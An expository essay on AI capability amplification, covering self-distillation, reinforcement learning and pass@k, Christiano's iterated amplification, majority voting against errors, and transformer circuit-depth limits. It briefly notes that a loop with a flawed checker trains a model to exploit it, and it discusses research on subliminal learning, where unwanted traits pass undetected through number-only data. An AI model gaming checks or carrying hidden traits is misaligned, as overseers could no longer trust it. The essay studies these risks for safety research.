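An amplified model can give excellent answers that are harmful to imitate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave DeepSeek's 7B model distilled from R1 difficult mathematics problems, with and without a correct solution. Without the solution, it got 30% right and wrote 13,054 tokens per answer, including about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution, it got 98% right in 1,873 tokens per answer and used about nine such words.

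They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. It had scored 54.8 on the 2024 AIME before this training. Training on the unaided answers lowered the score to 51.0, while training on the answers written with a solution in view lowered it to 20.2. After training on the second set, the model wrote as if the answer were already known, and on new problems it no longer expressed doubt about a step or tried another approach. SDPO with full solutions as feedback also reduced the AIME score, by about 40%.

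This seems to conflict with the results of Hübotter and colleagues, whose models became more accurate while writing answers about a third as long. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times, while the model trained with SDPO reached the correct answer in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. A model can skip the doubts when the test resembles the training problems, but they are useful in contest mathematics, where new problems need new approaches. As a remedy, *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) proposes following the informed teacher at tokens where uncertainty is low and moving away from it where uncertainty is high.

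### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether these loops teach a model to solve new problems or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds new ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the original model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

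Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning usually doesn't enable a model to solve problems that its base model can't. In their experiments, the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them with many. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using 120 AIME problems and Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since a model trained with it learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. The trained model's answers were also less varied. Sixteen answers to the same problem had 15.6 different openings on average before training and 3.2 afterwards.

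Large-k scores on AIME need some caution, though, because each problem has only 1,000 possible answers. A program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some of the base model's successes at large k may therefore be answers that were right by chance despite bad reasoning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite studies that also assessed the reasoning, with results more favourable to reinforcement learning.

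Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that the training does more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely. A sampling method that does exactly that gave no consistent gain on AIME. They then let the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, only 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain alone. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy by more than half, so the model has to learn when to pause as well as how. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model. Much of the improvement therefore seems possible without losing so much variety.

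Some studies also report evidence of new ability. Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning produced models that solved some problems the base model failed on no matter how many times it tried. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai and colleagues first found the problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many. They trained the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 of these problems, then used GRPO, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability in this study may have come from the teacher, although the model needed very few examples to start developing it.

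Light and colleagues used no outside teacher. They trained their model on one software task at a time, using tasks it had failed in all 64 of its first attempts, and it reached success rates of 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. But a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time, so these tasks may not have been impossible for it before training. The Manufactoria result is more convincing, because the model went from about two successes in 528 attempts to solving more than a third of new problems, with only feedback from running its own programs to help it.

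The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will usually fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 73% of the time. This looks like a new ability, but it came from making each step more reliable. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, is an extreme case. A player that moves at random could in principle play a perfect game, but nobody would say that it already knows how to play Go.

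The evidence suggests that short runs of reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail grading mostly make a language model more reliable. The clearer cases of new ability come from much longer training or from extra information, such as detailed feedback or a few solutions from a better model.

### How far the loop can run

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days, while the language-model loops of 2026 tend to level off early. Li, He and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three rounds of hints, and that a fifth round was slightly worse than a fourth. Light and colleagues' model stopped improving on its training tasks after about 20 updates, probably because its accounts of familiar tasks became repetitive. In the same study, GRPO's training score kept rising, but its score on new tasks fell from 48.0% to 46.0% between updates 40 and 90. Zhang, Li and colleagues found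 that their method became unstable once the model succeeded more often, and they suggest switching to GRPO at that point. These were small experiments, some lasting only hours, so they don't show where a leading company's training would level off.

Go has advantages that most tasks lack. Self-play supplies endless new positions of suitable difficulty, and the rules determine the correct result of every game. Language models need a steady supply of new problems, and most of the experiments above rely on known answers or automated tests. If the checker has a flaw, the loop will train the model to exploit it. For tasks that nobody can check directly, Paul Christiano proposed a version of iterated amplification in which the model breaks a hard question into easier ones.

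*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, presents this loop as one cause of rapid progress. In it, a leading company runs many copies of its model for longer to get better work, trains the next model to produce that work more quickly, and repeats. The scenario assumes that models will become good enough at judging work without a clear right answer for the loop to spread beyond mathematics and programming. It also assumes that the gains will continue over many rounds. The 2026 experiments support the basic mechanism on tasks that can be checked automatically, but they don't test the first assumption, and their early plateaus give some reason to doubt the second.

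## Iterated amplification for tasks nobody can check

Many valuable tasks cannot be checked against a game result, a known answer or a set of tests. A city can judge a transit plan by watching how it performs, but this takes about ten years for each plan. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, designed his form of iterated amplification for work that a person can neither do nor judge directly.

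OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a network of servers and routers. One person can't do the whole job but can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Splitting these further eventually produces questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

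### How the loop works

A person breaks a question into several sub-questions. Copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results into a final answer. The developer then trains the model to give that final answer without the sub-questions. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the easiest questions, and the model learns to answer those. Once the model can handle easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns to answer those too.

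Suppose the person always writes five sub-questions. After one round, a call to the new model replaces five calls to the original model. After four rounds, it replaces 5⁴ = 625. The full tree of questions also contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 points where someone splits a question and combines the answers. But nobody has to run the full tree, because each training example takes five calls to the current model and one person's effort in every round. If each of the 625 original calls did ten minutes' worth of human work, one call to the final model would do more than 100 hours' worth.

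Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019) compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, with question splitting in place of tree search. The comparison fails in one respect, because game results correct AlphaGo Zero's evaluations, while the only standard for a good answer in Christiano's loop is how the person splits questions and combines answers. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

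The loop can produce a capable model that people can trust only if four premises hold. People must be able to split hard tasks into easier ones. Errors on the easier tasks must not ruin the overall answer. A model of affordable size must be able to learn to produce the amplified system's answers. And training must preserve that system's intentions in the model.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five small computational problems, using a program in place of the person. A second network learned to imitate how this program split questions and combined answers, so they didn't have to call the program for every training example.

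| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half the shuffles, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Look up the definition, find the values of the variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
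| Wildcard search | What is the total of all entries matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

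For example, to find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program splits the question into where the item is after six shuffles and where that position leads after six more, then looks up the last shuffle. Questions about 32 to 63 shuffles need five levels of splitting. To find the shortest path, the program gets two candidates for the first stop and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. This comparison gives the model something to learn from even when its guesses are poor.

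On all five tasks, the amplified model performed about as well as a network of the same kind trained on the correct answers, and its training was at worst modestly slower. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used none, only the thousands of calls in the table. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer required 3 to 10 calls to both the model and the network that imitated the program.

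On permutation powering, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. That system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from the model at once. The losses at each level were too small to stop the model from learning.

These experiments support the premise that a model can learn amplified answers, at least for small, regular problems. They can't support the premise about splitting, because Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that a short program can split perfectly. The program could also look up individual facts and always got the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

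### Can people split hard questions?

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task among copies of a model doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel aren't a problem. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which the copies don't have.

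Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, doubted in 2018 that this would extend to difficult intellectual work. He imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks, when none would have time to understand the problem. He thought they could succeed only by following rules, like clerks, as parts of a larger program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions wouldn't protect anyone, because none of them could tell whether the program was doing something harmful.

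Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful computation without knowing it. He also accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expects people to reach good enough answers through amplification, even if each has only a short time to think. He thinks the disagreement is about whether intellectual work can be split up, and he would resolve it by running experiments on simple tasks where the two sides expect different results.

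Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to collect this kind of evidence. In 2019, researchers connected with it proposed testing whether a model that learns to split high-school mathematics problems into sub-problems does better than one that learns only from the answers. Mathematics is convenient for a first test because the answers are known, but success there would not show whether people can split a policy question, where even the right sub-questions are disputed.

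Splitting a task also helps only if the model can answer the parts. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, claim that groups of models can improve on an ability the base model already has but can't supply one it lacks. Their models read invented documents and tried to guess a hidden string, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year that appeared elsewhere. In the group version, one copy extracted facts, another proposed how the string might be built, and a third produced guesses.

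| Model | Solved by one copy | Solved by a group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 33.3% | 80.0% | 46.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 0.0% | 26.7% | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3 |

These figures don't support the claim. DeepSeek-V2, which solved nothing alone, gained twice as much as Mixtral, and LLaMA-2 gained the same as Mixtral. Each percentage comes from only 15 trials, so Mixtral's improvement is a change from six successes to eight. Steele and Katz report a p-value of 0.014 for it, but the standard exact test on those counts gives about 0.7, so chance could easily explain the difference. Groups of the two weakest models did solve fewer problems than one copy of either stronger model, but only by a few trials. The groups also received feedback on failed guesses, which would not be available for a task that nobody can check.

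### Do errors stay contained?

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and the model makes a mistake on 1% of them. It will complete the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now let three copies answer each step independently and keep the majority answer. A step fails only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 97%. The four-round tree has 625 answers and 156 points where a question is split and the answers combined, or 781 steps in total. If every step must be right, single copies would succeed about once in 2,600 attempts, groups of three 79% of the time, and groups of five 99% of the time.

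Christiano had described this problem in 2016. If an amplified answer relies on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the answer has about a 10% chance of being bad, and further rounds increase that chance. His remedy was also a vote, in which three copies discuss the question, each propose an action, and then approve or reject the proposals. He noted that this is harder than voting on the result of a calculation. Good answers to an open question can differ, so the copies must recognise each other's good answers. A faulty copy much cleverer than the others could also talk them into a bad choice.

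Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose one step in 1,000 is of a kind the model always gets wrong. A 100-step task then succeeds at most about 90% of the time, however many copies vote.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

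Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. Each call saw only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software kept requesting answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of choosing the correct answer is

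1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate, the system would complete the whole puzzle about 34% of the time if it required a lead of three votes, and 99% of the time if it required four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was below 1%, and with a lead of three the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

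However, the errors were partly correlated. When the model ran twice on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both runs. But over the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent. Many of these shared errors came from replies that were very long or badly formatted, usually because the model's reasoning had become confused. Discarding such replies removed some of them. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

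The experiment shows that voting can limit errors over a very long task when somebody has already split it up. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, and each step had one correct answer that software could compare exactly. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and the main experiment tested only the first. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also let the model choose how to split the problem, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or can be split only in ways that are too hard to find.

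A further difficulty with Christiano's loop is that the next model may learn a wrong answer that wins the vote, and later votes among its copies won't reveal the error. The puzzle doesn't have this difficulty because GPT-4.1-mini stayed the same throughout.

### Can one model absorb the work of many?

Each round multiplies the work behind an answer by five, but the network stays the same size. After ten rounds, a single call would have to replace nearly ten million calls to the original model. No network could carry out every step in the tree in one call, so the loop can continue only if the network learns shortcuts.

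Christiano and colleagues expect that a model can often learn to answer a question directly, even if its training data came from breaking such questions into sub-questions. The sub-questions only produce training data, so the trained model can solve the problem in a completely different way, perhaps by considering it as a whole. Their networks did this on small problems, with six layers to read the facts and three to answer questions about them. But AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well alone as it did with search, and some computations have too many consecutive steps for a single forward pass, a limit that the theory of circuit depth makes precise.

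Christiano wanted this training step to be safe as well as effective, which led to a discussion in the comments on his 2019 essay. One commenter, Ofer, argued that a developer who uses only training methods that people can trust will fall behind developers who use any method that works. Ofer guessed that OpenAI had a 5% chance of building an aligned system this way in at most twice the time it would need for an unrestricted one, a 30% chance in at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance in at most 100 times as long. Another commenter, Wei Dai, agreed that a developer who optimizes for both efficiency and safety will probably get less efficiency than one who optimizes for efficiency alone.

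Christiano was more hopeful. Ofer quoted his 2017 estimate of a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as good as the best agents trained with reinforcement learning. These numbers are all personal guesses, and the experiments since don't test them. The 2018 comparison found that computation per question doubled on small tasks, but it put no safety restrictions on how the model learned.

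### Does the copy keep the original's intentions?

Christiano hopes the method will be safe because the model learns by imitation. A model that imitates a careful person working with well-meaning assistants should also be careful and well-meaning, whereas a model trained to maximize a score may do so in harmful ways. Yudkowsky thought the most interesting idea in the proposal was that a model that imitated a person exactly would also have that person's intentions.

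Yudkowsky objected that imitating someone exactly at a task is harder than doing the task well. For example, writing a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master is harder than writing one that beats him. Approximate imitation is easier, but it doesn't guarantee anything about properties the developer can't measure. He compared this to a program that passes every test of its ability to solve Rubik's Cubes but also secretly sends out phone signals.

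Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic and said he didn't rely on it. He proposed two safeguards instead. The amplified system, which is more capable than the model in training, would examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers would also search for situations in which the model would behave badly. He said both would be hard to achieve, and that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

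### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which bears on this premise. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

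A developer who read every training example would have seen only numbers. Imitation can therefore pass on traits, including unwanted ones, that inspecting the data would not reveal. Christiano's loop seems especially vulnerable to this, because each new model usually starts from the same base model as the copies it learns from.

A shared base model matters a great deal when the student learns from text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen on numbers written by a different model, OLMo, and OLMo on numbers written by Qwen. It tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers, and found no transfer in either direction. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, the OLMo student chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. The student of the teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers less often after training, at 6.2% instead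 of 11.3%.

A shared base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's full probability distributions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for certain trees and colours passed this way between models of different sizes, and between two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Changing the base model therefore does not reliably prevent this transfer with this kind of distillation.

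The effect is also sensitive to how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many parameters it adds. Qwen chose wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it chose them 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters.

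The effect also depended on the prompt. One student was trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual one. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

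This fragility is reassuring for a developer who worries about hidden bad traits, but it doesn't help Christiano's argument, which requires good intentions to carry over reliably in every situation and every round. A preference that vanishes when one line of the prompt changes is a poor model for that. The trait may also change when it is copied. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one trait affects 30 traits, and found that related traits tend to change together.

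### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Small changes in a trait could add up over many rounds of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, then trained a second model on the first one's outputs, a third on the second one's, and so on. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

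With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. In one run, optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when it had trained on 26. Larger training sets made the traits more stable, and one trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answering questions, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew, and one very optimistic model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

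Preference training gave a different result. This method uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable and the other less so. Roe and colleagues always treated the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the others. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but they mostly didn't grow when each cycle started again from the original. These preferences pushed in the same direction every time, so real feedback might produce less growth.

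The experiment leaves out the step in Christiano's loop where a person splits questions and combines answers. That step could correct a drifting trait or strengthen it. The experiment does suggest that restarting each round from the original model and training on plenty of examples would limit runaway growth. Fading is also a failure if the developer wants to keep the trait, as with honesty. Christiano and colleagues also expected that many important applications would replace imitation with a reward learned from the amplified system. That would make the loop more like preference training, where Roe and colleagues saw traits grow most reliably.

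## Circuit depth and what one forward pass can compute

An amplified system can take more consecutive steps if it is given more compute, but the number of layers in the network trained to copy it limits how many steps that network can take in one forward pass. The number of consecutive steps a problem needs is measured by its circuit depth.

### Adding numbers and following pointers

A circuit is a diagram of a calculation, made up of gates. Each gate takes values from the inputs or from other gates, performs one simple operation and passes the result on. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the time the calculation takes. The circuit depth of a problem is the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that solves it.

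Suppose a circuit has to add 1,024 numbers, and each gate can add two. Adding them one after another takes 1,023 steps. Adding them in pairs gives 512 sums, then 256, and so on, until one is left after 10 rounds. Both methods use 1,023 additions, but the second has a depth of 10. In general, adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

A circuit can follow a chain of pointers in far fewer rounds than the chain has steps, even though each step seems to depend on the one before. Suppose 1,024 numbered boxes each contain the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 1 and follow the numbers for 1,024 steps. In one round, the circuit replaces the number in every box, all at the same time, with the number in the box that number points to, so each box now points two steps ahead. After another round each box points four steps ahead, and after 10 rounds it points 1,024 steps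 ahead. Looking up one of 1,024 boxes takes about 10 levels of two-input gates, so this method cuts the depth from about 10,000 to about 100.

A calculation that looks sequential may therefore have a shallow circuit. The shortcut works here because a table of double steps is no bigger than a table of single steps. It is useless for a machine with 1,000 bits of memory, because a table showing where every possible state leads would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The standard example of a problem with no known shortcut is evaluating a large logic circuit whose wiring is part of the input. Most computer scientists believe no shortcut exists for this problem, but proving it would mean ruling out every possible shallow circuit.

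### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. During a forward pass, information moves up from one layer to the next and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. A longer prompt therefore adds a lot of parallel work but hardly any consecutive steps.

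Theorists use classes of circuits to describe what such a network can compute. The number of gates in these circuits may grow no faster than a power of the input length n. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, if we ignore a technical condition on how the circuits are generated.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Checking whether any input is 1 |
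| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus MAJORITY | Adding n numbers |
| NC1 | Grows with log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Tracking a long series of shuffles of five cups |
| TC1 | Grows with log n | The same as TC0 | Finding whether a path connects two points in a network |
| NC | Grows with a power of log n | At most two inputs | All of the above |
| P | No separate limit | At most two inputs | Evaluating a given circuit |

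A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. It suits transformers because attention also combines values from any number of earlier tokens in one operation. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows as a power of the input length.

The standard result is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. This result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers can grow slightly with input length. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit, AC0, for transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real ones do.

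*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width, or the number of blank tokens it gets as extra workspace, grows polynomially with the input length. A model can therefore have a huge number of parameters without being able to take many consecutive steps in one forward pass.

These results all apply to inputs that grow without limit. A fixed network may still solve a problem outside TC0 for every input up to some length, and its users may not need longer inputs.

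### What writing adds

Writing T tokens means running the layers T times in a row. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The model can do this by writing one token per gate. To evaluate a gate, it attends to the tokens that hold the gate's inputs, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. Each gate takes only a few layers, however deep the circuit is. A circuit of 1,000 gates, where each gate takes the previous gate's output as an input, needs about 1,000 tokens.

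With a polynomial number of tokens, the model can therefore solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper by having a transformer simulate an ordinary computer step by step. But if the number of written tokens grows only with log n, about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, a fixed-depth transformer can still solve only problems in TC0.

In the theorem by Li, Liu and colleagues, the network's width grows only as log n, but its number of parameters grows with the length of the chain. Only the table of position encodings is large enough to hold the description of an arbitrary circuit, and it has a separate entry for each position in the text, so a longer chain needs a longer table. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tiny network could solve anything if it wrote enough, though it is sometimes read that way.

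P also leaves out much of what people mean by reasoning. Checking a proof takes polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, even when a short proof exists. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still described as wide open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A chain of thought of polynomial length gives a model enough steps to carry out an efficient method, if one exists and the model knows it.

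### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

Merrill and Sabharwal also asked how many layers would be enough to solve two problems that probably lie outside TC0. The first is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking shuffled cups is an example, because the cups have a fixed number of arrangements. The second is graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. They regard graph connectivity as a core part of multistep reasoning, since a logical argument is a path from premises to a conclusion.

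Both yield to the same kind of shortcut as the pointers. For a regular language, each symbol is a small table showing which state follows each state. The network combines neighbouring tables in pairs until one table describes the whole string. For connectivity, it starts with single links and repeatedly doubles the distance:

reach₂ₐ(i, j) is true if, for some point k, reachₐ(i, k) and reachₐ(k, j) are both true

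Here reachₐ(i, j) means that a path of at most a links leads from i to j. Merrill and Sabharwal turn these methods into explicit transformers. Theirs use 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a string of n symbols and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 for a graph of n points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The table applies these formulas to two common depths.

| Layers | Longest string | Largest graph | Tokens to process that graph |
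|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 symbols | 128 points | 2.1 million |
| 80 | 262,144 symbols | 2.1 billion points | about 10²⁸ |

Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 symbols for the strings, but those figures ignore the rounding. They also call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded, but for graphs this is true only of the limit set by the number of layers. The construction makes up for limited depth with a very large amount of parallel work. It needs n³ blank tokens to hold the intermediate results for a graph of n points, so a model that can read a million tokens could handle only about 100 points.

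The extra depth doesn't require extra parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal prove their main result for looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. Their design for regular languages has 17 distinct layers and repeats eight of them, once for each doubling of the input length. For a string of 64 symbols, it runs the equivalent of 57 layers.

### Which results rest on conjectures

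Most results so far show what transformers can do, and these are fully proved. Claims about what they can't do usually combine a proof with the unproved assumption that two complexity classes differ.

| Claim | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|
| A fixed-depth transformer that answers at once stays within TC0 | None |
| With T written tokens, it can compute what T gates can | None |
| A number of layers that grows with log n is enough for regular languages and connectivity | None |
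| With numbers of fixed precision, a fixed depth is not enough to track shuffled cups | None |
| With slightly growing precision, it is still not enough | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| A fixed depth is not enough for connectivity in directed graphs | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Depth that grows with log n is not enough to evaluate circuits | NC ≠ P |

NL is the class of problems that reduce to connectivity in a network of one-way links. The result in the fourth row doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't track the cups. But it assumes that precision stays fixed while the input grows without limit. At ordinary input lengths, 16-bit numbers may be precise enough to behave like numbers whose precision grows with the input.

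AI systems settled many famous questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but apparently none of these three. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October. One proves that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to a computer with very little memory. None of the results separates any two of the classes TC0, NC1, NL, NC and P.

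The closest result came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Anthropic's proof shows that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a table. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Boolean circuits, which use AND, OR and NOT gates, may be much more powerful, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least about n^2.25 operations, but Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that this proof covers arithmetic circuits and leaves the question open for Boolean ones.

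A widely held conjecture can also turn out to be false. Since 1999, many hardness results had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that testing whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the faster algorithm OpenAI used to disprove it in October. None of the claims in the table depends on that hypothesis. Because of the refutation, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in a related conjecture, P ≠ NP, from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

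If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, a fixed number of layers could track any series of shuffles. This might make no practical difference, because the network could need to be far wider than anyone can build. Fortnow makes a similar point about P versus NP, where a polynomial-time algorithm could exist and still be too slow to use.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study the transformer directly, so their proofs don't rely on the conjectures. They consider decoder-only models, in which each token can see only the tokens before it, as in ordinary language models. The task is to apply L functions, described in the prompt, one after another. They prove that a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length, while one more layer makes the task exponentially easier. They also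 prove that writing intermediate steps makes some tasks exponentially easier.

Their result is a genuine proof that depth matters, but it says nothing about models of realistic size. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, restates the condition under which failure is certain:

H × d × p ≤ n^(1 / 2⁴ᴸ)

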